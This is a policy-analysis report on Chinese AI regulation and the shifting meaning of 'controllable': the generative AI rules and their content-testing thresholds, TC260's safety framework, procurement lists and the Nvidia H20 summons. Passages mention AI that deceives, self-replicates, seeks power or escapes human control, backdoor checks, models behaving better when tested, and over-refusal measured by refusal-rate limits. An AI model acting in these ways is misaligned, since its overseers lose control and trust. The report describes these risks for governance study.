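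The two concerns appear side by side in Gao's later work. In March 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a large advisory project on AI's "safety and independent controllability" (安全与自主可控). One of its papers, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues including Gao, is about the dangers of artificial general intelligence. It recommends interpretable models, strict constraints on a system's basic values and care in choosing its motivations, none of which would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

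Another paper from the project, Zhu and Wang's *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究* (2021), defines content security partly as protection against theft and tampering, and partly as making sure that information meets political, legal and moral requirements. *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*, a paper on AI chips and software in the Academy's journal, calls for domestic development to end dependence on foreign technology. By 2021, specialists could evidently treat AI's behaviour, output and supply chain as different problems, even when one project covered more than one of them.

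In 2017 the State Council's drafters most likely took a familiar Chinese official phrase and applied it to broad worries about AI. Between 2019 and 2021, scholars probably drew largely on the foreign debate on AI ethics to give it a more exact meaning, which included explainable systems and a right to stop them. This would explain why the phrase has the same characters as in the bank rules but is defined differently. The account is inferred from wording and institutions, and a surviving draft of the 2017 plan could disprove it.

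The newer meaning lasted in writing about AI. CISS's 2024 entry on controllability relies on AI documents and does not cite the 2018 standard for controllable IT products. Like the 2021 norms, it assigns ultimate responsibility to humans.

The older meaning also remained in use. Xi's call to give 安全可控 and open innovation equal weight dates from 2019, the year of the governance principles, and a Sichuan University compilation lists it among his remarks on internet policy. In June 2021, experts applied the English version, "safe and controllable", to AI in *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say* (Cheng, 2021). One of them, Zhang Bo, argued that the AI industry could not develop healthily if it had safety problems. An official in those years could thus read the same four characters in a cybersecurity text and in a text on AI ethics, where they referred to protection from different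 dangers.

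## The rules for generative AI services, 2023–2025

China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI cover both the content a model generates and the chips and software it runs on, but they never use the word 可控 ("controllable"). The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services on 10 July 2023. TC260 then set out what companies had to do, first in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. All three texts are about 安全 ("safety" or "security"), so the evidence for control in the sense of controlling content comes from what a company must do for its service to count as 安全.

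### The Interim Measures of July 2023

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, and its later paragraphs cover discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for generated content as its producer, much as a website is responsible for its own articles. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report to the authorities.

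The CAC's April 2023 draft had been stricter. Singer and Sheehan call its requirement that all training data and outputs be true, accurate, objective and diverse effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version requires only effective measures to improve training data. It also exempts companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore let its own analysts use a model with no restrictions on output about Taiwan without breaching the Measures, though other laws still apply.

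Article 6 encourages indigenous innovation in algorithms, frameworks, chips and supporting software, and in the same sentence encourages international cooperation. Its last sentence encourages the use of "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) chips, software, tools, computing power and data resources. The Cybersecurity Law uses the same Chinese phrase for network products, but China Law Translate's English translation has "safe and reliable", which hides the connection.

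Article 6 is only an encouragement, so ignoring it is not illegal, and it sets no test of trustworthiness. Because it covers data as well as chips, "trustworthy" can refer to political content as well as security. A chip is untrustworthy mainly because of what its supplier might do, but a collection of web pages can be untrustworthy because someone has tampered with it or because it is full of banned political writing. The drafters did not have to choose between the two meanings, and probably saw no reason to.

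### Filed models and foreign models

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Measures contain little about services that one company builds on another's model, except a requirement that the underlying model have a lawful source.

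In October 2023, TC260 proposed a stricter rule. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) would have barred providers from even developing a product on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) unless the model was on file with the regulator. TC260's final document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), applied the rule only to providing a service. A start-up could therefore experiment with an unfiled model but could not launch a public product on it.

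Neither version mentions nationality, and unfiled Chinese and American models both fail, but the rule affected foreign models much more. Early Chinese developers had drawn on Llama, a model the American company Meta lets anyone download, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. Meta had little reason to go through a Chinese censorship review for a model it gave away. *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, interpreted the clause as excluding unregistered American open-source models and expected it to hurt start-ups that had built on Llama 2.

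MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024) reports that a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" if they wanted to file their own models, but that approval would be simple if they used Chinese models that already had it. Article 20 of the Measures lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures", presumably blocking, against services hosted abroad that break Chinese rules. Before the Measures took effect, a leading app store had removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the store's operator cited missing permits under an earlier regulation on synthetic media.

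The clause disappeared from the national standard, but the practice behind it continued. A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government describes two procedures. A company with its own model files it through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application up to the CAC. A company whose service calls a model already on file follows a separate procedure called registration (登记). A company that calls an unfiled foreign model cannot use registration.

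Apple's experience suggests that little had changed by 2026. The CAC registered Apple's AI service that July, about two years after the company had announced it, and Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would power the features in China, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). An American company could offer AI to the Chinese public, but using a Chinese model. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* adds that Alibaba's model had to include a real-time content filter.

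The exemption for internal use suggests that "secure" had not come to mean "Chinese". If officials had mainly feared that an American company would cut off its model, they would have worried most about banks, power companies and factories that run their operations on it, but the Measures exempt such uses as long as the public does not get the output. The Measures apply when the public can read what the model writes, as a censor would want. Protection for Chinese AI companies was at least a convenient by-product, and some officials may have wanted it for its own sake.

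### The supply of chips and software

TC260-003 also contains a supply-chain rule in the older sense. Providers must assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power they use to train and run a model, focusing on whether supply will be continuous and stable. These four items come first on Article 6's list, in the same order, so the rule was evidently meant to turn what Article 6 encourages into a duty.

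The clause requires only an assessment and sets no pass mark or minimum share of Chinese chips. On a literal reading, a company complies if it reports that all its processors are American and that the US government could stop further deliveries at any time, though a regulator might object. Under a second, optional provision, chips should support secure boot, in which the hardware checks, before the software starts, that nobody has altered it. Foreign chips could meet this provision, whose stated purpose is a "secure and trustworthy" environment.

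The October draft had no such clause, and CSET highlights the addition. TC260 may have added it because the US government widened its export controls on AI chips on 17 October 2023, six days after the draft came out.

The clause was still in the May 2024 draft of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), but not in the final version, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025).

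| Provision | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only foundation models on file | Yes, even for development | Yes, for services | Not in the main text | No |
| Assess the supply of chips and software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Be cautious about AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself | No | Yes, as a general duty | Not in the main text | No |

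The drafters have not explained the deletions. Fear of American export controls persisted in 2025, so a more likely reason is that the standard had become a manual for filing and testing services and officials preferred to deal with chips elsewhere. The standard does not repeal TC260-003, so a cautious company might keep doing the supply assessment.

The remaining requirements in the 2025 standard are closer to ordinary computer security. Providers must audit the code and open-source frameworks they use, keep backups so that the service can continue, and regularly check the model for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes the model behave differently. Whoever trained the original model might have planted one, so the check guards against the supplier as well as against unexpected behavior by the model.

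### How a company tests its model's answers

Every revision kept the content rules, which are the most precise part of these texts. A company can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. If it runs them itself, TC260-003 requires its legal representative and the managers responsible for the security and legal parts of the assessment to sign the report.

The starting point is the list of 31 risks, which falls into five groups:

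- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, from inciting subversion to pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial offences, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- two failings, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, that matter in sensitive uses such as medical information and automatic control.

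Much of this would be familiar to EU regulators. The first group most clearly reflects the party-state's own interests, and the testing rules give it extra weight.

The company first samples each source of training data, before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data. To check the filtering, people review at least 4,000 random items, and software scans at least a tenth of the data. In the human review, 96 percent of the items must be clean, and in the software scan, 98 percent. The software relies partly on a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the socialist-values group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company should update the library every week.

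Next the company writes three banks of questions, which it should update every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to fill the rest. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that the model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

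The company then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 2024 document requires this result from each of three checks, by human readers, a keyword search and a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories), while the 2025 standard combines the last two. The tests apply to the model's raw output, so the company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The company also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

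The 2025 standard left these numbers largely unchanged but rearranged them. TC260-003 recommends the bank sizes and makes the pass rates compulsory. The 2025 standard puts the 90 percent rate in its main text and the bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. Companies would be unwise to treat the appendix as optional, because the standard's introduction says the standard supports the filing process.

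### A service that passes and one that fails

Suppose that in 2024 a travel company in Xi'an and a homework-help company in Wuhan each build a chatbot on a Chinese model filed with regulators and run it on American chips. Each company has written an assessment of its chip supply. They get the following results.

| Test | Requirement | Travel chatbot | Homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers out of 1,000, judged by people | At least 900 | 934 | 991 |
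| Clean answers out of 1,000, judged by keyword search | At least 900 | 921 | 988 |
| Clean answers out of 1,000, judged by a classification model | At least 900 | 917 | 985 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 288 | 299 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 11 | 42 |

The travel chatbot passes even though human readers found a problem in 66 of its answers. The homework chatbot rarely writes anything forbidden, but it fails because its developers made it refuse almost any question about modern Chinese history. Formally, it "partially" meets the requirements, and the company can explain how it plans to fix the fault. The company now has to train the model to discuss that history acceptably.

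The limit on refusals is strong evidence for the content sense. The regulator wants models to discuss China's political system and national heroes, whereas it could simply let them refuse if it only wanted to suppress forbidden speech. TC260-003 also tells providers to guide models towards "positive" content. But the limit doesn't prove a purely political aim, because it also has a commercial use, since users don't want a chatbot that refuses to answer.

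If the travel company had built on an unfiled copy of Llama, it would have broken the rule on filed models even with the same 934 clean answers. Using only Chinese chips would not have changed its scores.

The CAC's own checks had similar priorities. According to Singer and Sheehan, its specialised teams concentrated on whether models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. They suggest that officials may tolerate some errors because a chatbot's slip about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. They count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. In a note on the 2024 draft standard, CSET's translators judged that it was mainly about stopping content the party finds objectionable, in which they included pornography, defamation and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the party.

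### Obedience and the ability to stop a system

None of the prescribed tests measures whether a model stops when ordered to, or whether it would try to evade its operators' control. The scores of both chatbots in the example would stay the same even if they ignored a shutdown command.

TC260-003 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons. But this passage is in Chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to show that they had acted on it. Three months later, the main text of the draft national standard no longer included the passage.

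A few other provisions come close to addressing the subject. Article 14 of the Measures assumes that a provider can stop its model from generating, but it concerns illegal content. The 2025 standard requires emergency measures for models, which an assessor checks only by reading the company's documents. Providers must also improve how well a model responds to users' intentions, but the assessor only checks that they have a technical plan.

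The refusal test comes closer to measuring control over the system itself, because it would reveal a model that answers questions its developers trained it to refuse. In that respect, the content rules give Chinese developers practice in making models behave as intended. However, a regulator can learn very little from prepared questions about an AI agent that can run programs and spend money, because the concern is what the agent does when nobody has asked it a question.

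In The Star's report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that California requires AI companies to plan for a system that escapes human control, while China's pre-launch rules focus more on information control and data protection.

The 2025 standard added a section on models that run on a user's own phone or computer, which makes the provider supervise the device on the regulator's behalf. The provider must activate the service through official channels, send security updates whenever the device is online, and install a module that checks the model's output against keywords and keeps logs. This is far from the idea of control in the procurement rules. The 2018 standard for controllable products treated the supplier as the threat, and counted unauthorised remote control of a customer's machine and forced updates as abuses. The two standards don't strictly conflict,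 because a user who accepts the terms of service has presumably authorised these functions.

Rule-making continued after the standard took effect. In December 2025 Beijing published draft rules for "humanlike" companion chatbots. The rules would forbid companies to design these chatbots as a replacement for social life and require companies to step in when users seem likely to harm themselves. In January 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft guide to the security of AI applications. Its drafters included two of the largest state banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

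## The national AI safety framework of 2024 and 2025

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and revised it on 15 September 2025. The framework lists AI risks with countermeasures for each. It covers chip supply and the danger of AI that copies or modifies itself, both of which TC260's final standard for generative AI leaves out. Because it includes foreign export restrictions, harmful content and AI that escapes human control, it is a good place to see whether Chinese specialists treat these as one problem or several.

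### How the catalogue works

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two categories. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from models and algorithms, training data, or the chips and software that an AI system runs on. The other thirteen arise when people use AI. TC260 sorts these into cyberspace risks, real-world risks, "cognitive" risks such as propaganda, and ethical risks.

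A table at the end pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. Hallucinations, for example, appear under models and algorithms as "unreliable output". The technical countermeasures are to make the system easier to explain and to follow secure development standards. The governance measures include public research on explainability.

The technical countermeasures are fairly specific to each risk, but the governance measures are not. All thirteen application risks share the same five, among them training more specialists and cooperating with other countries. Version 1.0 also doesn't rank the risks, which range from phishing emails to machines seizing power, so a reader can't tell which ones worried TC260 most.

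### Two entries in version 1.0

TC260 listed supply disruption among the inherent risks. According to the entry, the AI industry depends on a highly globalized supply chain, and "certain countries" may use export restrictions and other coercive measures to "maliciously disrupt" it, cutting off chips, software and tools. The drafters were evidently thinking of American controls on AI chips. "Inherent" is an odd label for an embargo, which is a political act rather than a technical flaw. TC260 probably used it for anything that could go wrong with the ingredients of an AI system.

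The framework attributes supply interruptions to governments, whereas the 2018 standard for controllable IT products attributed them to suppliers. The framework therefore covers embargoes, which the standard handled badly.

The technical countermeasure is to consider the supply-chain security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to find and repair flaws in hardware and software. Repairs help against a back door but not against an embargo, for which the governance measure is more relevant. TC260 wants the industry to share knowledge, release technology as open source, develop chips and software jointly, and use more diverse suppliers. It does not specifically ask for Chinese chips, although a Chinese company that has lost access to American chips would find most of its alternatives in China.

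The last of the 26 entries, listed under ethical risks, has the English title "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 describes a scenario, with no supplier or foreign government involved, in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans".

TC260's countermeasure is much narrower than the risk. TC260 recommends efficient emergency management and control measures for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health. These could help if an AI system began sending abnormal commands to a power grid. But a model that copies itself might come from a software company or a university laboratory, which the countermeasure doesn't mention. TC260 also prescribes the same measures for AI's effects on the traditional social order,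 including changing views on employment and having children, though emergency controls seem unlikely to help with those.

| | Interrupted supply | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Foreign governments that restrict exports | The AI system itself |
| Category in version 1.0 | Inherent risk, from AI systems | Application risk, ethical |
| Technical countermeasure in version 1.0 | Consider the security of supplies and repair flaws | Emergency controls in key sectors |
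| Governance measures in version 1.0 | Open source, joint development, more diverse suppliers, information sharing and emergency response | The five measures common to all application risks |
| Treatment in version 2.0 | Supply-chain and open-source security among the governance measures | Derivative risk, with circuit breakers and one-click control |

Neither entry in the official English text of version 1.0 calls for anything to be "controllable". The supply-chain entry does not mention control, and although the other has "uncontrollable" in its title, Chinese usually expresses that idea with 失控 ("loss of control") or 脱离控制 ("escaping control"), neither of which contains 可控 ("controllable").

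The framework does use the positive term when it advises organisations that use AI in key sectors to regularly audit the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of their AI systems. These nouns match the three adjectives in the leaders' formula. The same list includes keeping AI under human authorization and control, being able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident, and, as a separate item, supply-chain security. TC260 would have had little need for that separate item if it had used "controllability" to mean independence from foreign suppliers.

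The framework's provisions on data also reflect the older concern with users' rights against suppliers. TC260 wants developers to respect users' rights "to control, to be informed, and to choose" when collecting and processing information. Two of these resemble rights in the 2018 standard.

The framework's opening principles, however, call for AI that is safe, reliable, equitable and transparent, but do not include "controllable". The omission is slightly surprising because TC260 wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), by CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, quotes the initiative's four qualities for AI technology as 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 ("safety, reliability, controllability and fairness"). But controllability appears later in the framework, so its absence from one list is weak evidence that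 the drafters had doubts about it.

### What version 2.0 added

China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the 2025 revision with research institutes and companies. Jiang (2025) reports in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the drafters said they revised the framework because of advances "beyond expectation", especially reasoning models and small, capable open-source models that anyone can run.

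The new version has a third category, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists job losses and pressure on energy supplies as examples. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the category now also includes the danger of AI escaping human control.

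The drafters kept most of the wording of that entry but added that AI might make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence. Such leaps would make the danger harder to manage, because regulators who planned to tighten the rules as systems steadily improved might not have time to do so.

The remedy also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current passes a limit. An AI equivalent might halt an agent that tries to open a forbidden network connection, while one-click control presumably lets a person stop it immediately. Either could work on a system still running on its operator's machines, but would do little about a copy that the system had already placed somewhere else.

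Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Assessors choose a level based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. The maker's nationality is not a factor. An agent that schedules hospital operations could receive a higher grade after an upgrade made it more capable, even if its chips, supplier and task stayed the same.

Two other additions give more prominence to control over the system. One is a fifth governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control"). The other is an addendum on the basic principles of trustworthy AI, which requires ultimate human control and value alignment, meaning that an AI system's goals and behaviour should match human values. Sheehan and Singer note that human control comes first in the addendum. People must keep final decision-making power at critical stages.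 The ethical norms of 2021 gave people a general right to halt a system, whereas the addendum calls for a control system at particular stages of the AI system's operation.

Trust in the addendum depends largely on whether people can still overrule an AI system, whereas "trustworthy" (可信) in the Cybersecurity Law refers mainly to the maker of a product. Value alignment is more ambiguous, because Chinese regulators could take it to include the "core socialist values" that chatbots must uphold. A politically unacceptable answer would then count as a failure of alignment.

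Like the Tsinghua glossary, version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" (失控) for the spread of knowledge about nuclear and other weapons. The term is therefore a less reliable sign that a text is about losing control of an AI system than an English reader might expect.

Open source creates a tension between the two entries. Version 1.0 recommends it as protection against interrupted supply, because a foreign government can't easily take back software that users have already downloaded. For the same reason, a developer can't recall or switch off an open model that turns out to be dangerous. The 2025 version warns that flaws in such models could spread to products built on them and that criminals could retrain them. It proposes only to assess the spread of flaws more carefully, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Chinese officials had good reasons not to go further, since open models were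 serving the country well and restricting them would have weakened one of its defences against foreign pressure.

### How Hong Yanqing explains the new principle

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a commentary on version 2.0. According to Jiang, Hong says the new principle is meant to ensure that the evolution of AI remains "safe, reliable and controllable". Hong adds that AI must stay firmly under human control and that the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

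This is unusually clear evidence for the system sense. Chinese leaders generally use the three adjectives without defining them, but Hong says what they protect against, and it has nothing to do with chips or suppliers. The principle's title contains "trustworthy" and "loss of control" but not "controllable", so Hong supplied the formula. Hong, a cybersecurity specialist, evidently considered it the natural way to describe keeping advanced AI under human control, even though "secure and controllable" had long referred to suppliers in that field.

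This evidence is limited because Jiang paraphrases the commentary in English and Hong was explaining an official document sympathetically. The choice of words may reflect loyalty to the leadership's language as much as independent analysis. Xi had used the formula at the Politburo that April, and has also mentioned loss of control. But Hong still had to decide what the formula meant, and could have connected it to technological independence, as many writers on cybersecurity would have done.

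Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, interpreted the revision in much the same way but did not use the formula. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

Official usage around the same release was looser. In the announcement that Geopolitechs translated, a CNCERT official hoped for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". An ecosystem includes companies, chips and software as well as models, so "controllable" could have either the supply-chain or the system sense. The official then spoke about cross-border cooperation, which makes a demand for Chinese-only technology unlikely but otherwise does little to clarify the meaning.

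### The older phrase in version 3.0

TC260 published a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the framework's guiding principle as 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, "strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". The bank regulator had applied the same phrase, 安全可控, to servers and routers in 2014.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) puts 安全可控 in a different context. It says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and has begun to improve itself in a way that speeds up its own development. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed what people can foresee and control, and gives the guiding principle in the next paragraph. The preface also discusses automated cyberattacks, which 安全可控 presumably covers too, but does not mention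 export restrictions.

Version 3.0 keeps the principle on preventing loss of control and the addendum on trustworthy AI. Its main structural addition is an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up about nine pages in Chinese, compared with about two for trustworthy AI. The contents page also uses 可控 for a regulator's control over an experiment, in a heading on "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision.

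### Legal force and the missing test

None of the three versions is binding, so a company that ignores the advice on circuit breakers breaks no rule. In its announcement, the CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260, which puts it below even a recommended national standard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, also classifies it as non-binding guidance.

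The framework can still lead to binding rules through standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI applications. If that standard attached duties to the highest grades, companies could have to prove that they had addressed part of the framework's entry on loss of control.

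As of late 2026, however, no national standard or compulsory test appears to have done this. The tests in the generative AI standard do not cover it. A useful test would have to put an agent in a realistic setting, give it a reason to keep running, order it to stop, and then check what it did. Assessors would also have to allow for models that detect a test and behave better during it.

In July 2025 CAICT and other institutions released a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), these expanded an industry pledge of December 2024 and added the prevention of risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. However thorough the testing is, a company that would do badly can avoid it by not signing.

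### Whether the catalogue matters

Sceptics can point to the contrast between this document and the binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, and cites other scholars who find that the binding rules emphasise content. A committee can easily add a paragraph on catastrophic risk to a catalogue. It also had a diplomatic reason to do so, because the first two versions both came with official English translations and were presented as serving a Chinese initiative on global governance.

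Evidence from China's institutions also supported the sceptics. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They found that the network mainly represented China abroad and did not appear designed to test advanced models itself, although some of its members ran their own tests. They judged that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth from AI.

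Sheehan and Singer accept much of this, including that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, but they reply that the framework seems aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to comply with any resulting standards. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and the labelling rules support that expectation.

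But labels help people trace what AI has written or drawn, which Chinese regulators already wanted and companies already knew how to provide. Those standards came quickly, which shows that an entry in the catalogue can soon become a requirement when the regulator wants it and the engineering is ready. The engineering for loss of control is much less mature in every country, so the lack of a test by late 2026 is weak evidence that Chinese officials don't care about it. But without a test, the system sense of "controllable" is much better established in Chinese guidance than in the requirements a developer must meet before launching a model.

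## Approved-product lists and the replacement of foreign AI chips

TC260's framework only advises AI companies to use more diverse suppliers. For office computers, the Chinese government was already replacing foreign products with Chinese ones under a programme called Xinchuang (信创), short for "IT application innovation". *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) traces the change through government tenders. In 2018, Ningbo's customs office preferred Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers with Intel processors. Five years later, it asked for servers from Chinese companies with Huawei chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise earned an estimated 14.1 percent of its revenue in China in 2018 and 4 percent in 2023.

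### Document 79

Document 79, the best-known instruction in the programme, has never been made public. According to Lin, officials issued it in September 2022 through SASAC, the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies, and showed it to senior officials and executives without letting them make copies. It reportedly orders state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027, and to report every quarter on their progress in replacing email, personnel and business management software.

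SASAC probably issued two documents numbered 79. The public one, *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022), which CSET translated, encourages innovation within state-owned companies but does not mention removing foreign software. CSET treats it as the public version of the Document 79 that Lin described. But the notice refers to the "spirit" of the 20th Party Congress, which met in October 2022, so SASAC cannot have issued it in September. If there were two documents, the public notice is not evidence against Lin's report. That report relies on unnamed sources, although the procurement records that the Wall Street Journal reviewed are consistent with it.

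If Lin's account is right, the only test in Document 79 is whether software is foreign. An American supplier could in principle have passed under the 2014 bank rules by disclosing source code or promising ten years of support, but neither would be enough under Document 79.

### How a product gets on the approved lists

Purchasing offices required to buy Chinese products need to know which ones are good enough. On 26 December 2023, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published the first list of processors, operating systems and databases rated "secure and reliable" (安全可靠). All 18 processors were from Chinese designers, including Huawei and Phytium, and none were from Intel or AMD. The finance and industry ministries told party and government offices at township level and above to ask for approved processors and operating systems when buying computers.

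To get on the list, a developer applies to the testing body, which assesses the product's core technology and security, and the company's ability to keep developing it. The testing body awards grade I or the higher grade II, and the result is valid for three years. The official guide describes the aim as measuring a product's 安全可控性 ("security and controllability") from design to after-sales service. The lists therefore apply much the same idea as the 2018 standard for controllable products, under a slightly different name. Unlike the 2018 standard, which sets out its indicators, the lists give only a grade, so a rejected company's rivals and customers cannot tell what was wrong with its product.

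The same testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, had earlier assessed security and Chinese origin separately. Its application rules of May 2021 offered one test that graded a product's security and another for "independent originality" (自主原创), each with its own application form. A product could presumably do well on one test and badly on the other. The newer evaluation considers technology and security together, which makes it harder for a secure foreign product to qualify.

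Buyers also need approved products to work with each other. *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023), the government's purchasing standard for operating systems, requires a desktop system to run on ARM, LoongArch, MIPS, SW64 and x86 processors, and the buyer can specify which of them it needs. An office that uses the Kylin operating system on Loongson processors could then switch to Huawei's processors and keep Kylin, so it would not have to retrain its staff or depend on a single processor maker, even a Chinese one. Under the August 2023 draft of the standard, bidders generally only had to promise that their product complied, and the buyer would check on delivery.

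A Guangzhou company might sell accounting software that runs only on Windows and Intel processors. To keep its government customers, it would have to rewrite the parts that depend on Windows and test the result on several kinds of Chinese machine. According to a guide to Kylin's test centre in Guangzhou, the centre offers free help, including servers to test on, advice on moving the software, and certificates showing that two products work together. Its machines use processors from Phytium, Huawei, Loongson, Hygon and Zhaoxin.

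Several of these processors are based partly on foreign technology. Hygon's began with designs licensed from AMD, and Huawei's and Phytium's use the instruction set of the British company ARM. In practice, Xinchuang requires office equipment to come from a Chinese supplier but does not require all of the underlying technology to be Chinese.

The substitutes have improved, but from a low base. A local official told Lin that opening and closing one spreadsheet under Kylin took an entire day in 2016. The official compared the latest version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. Chinese companies did better in databases, where they took more than half of the domestic market for the first time in 2022. Even so, some state-owned companies delayed replacing their core business systems because they doubted Chinese products would be stable enough.

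### The H20 affair

Chinese AI companies had a harder choice than government offices because Chinese chips could not match Nvidia's. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could still sell in China. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which in effect banned its sale there, but reversed this that summer.

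On 31 July 2025, just as sales were about to resume, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, and Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reported the summons. The CAC said, in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control.

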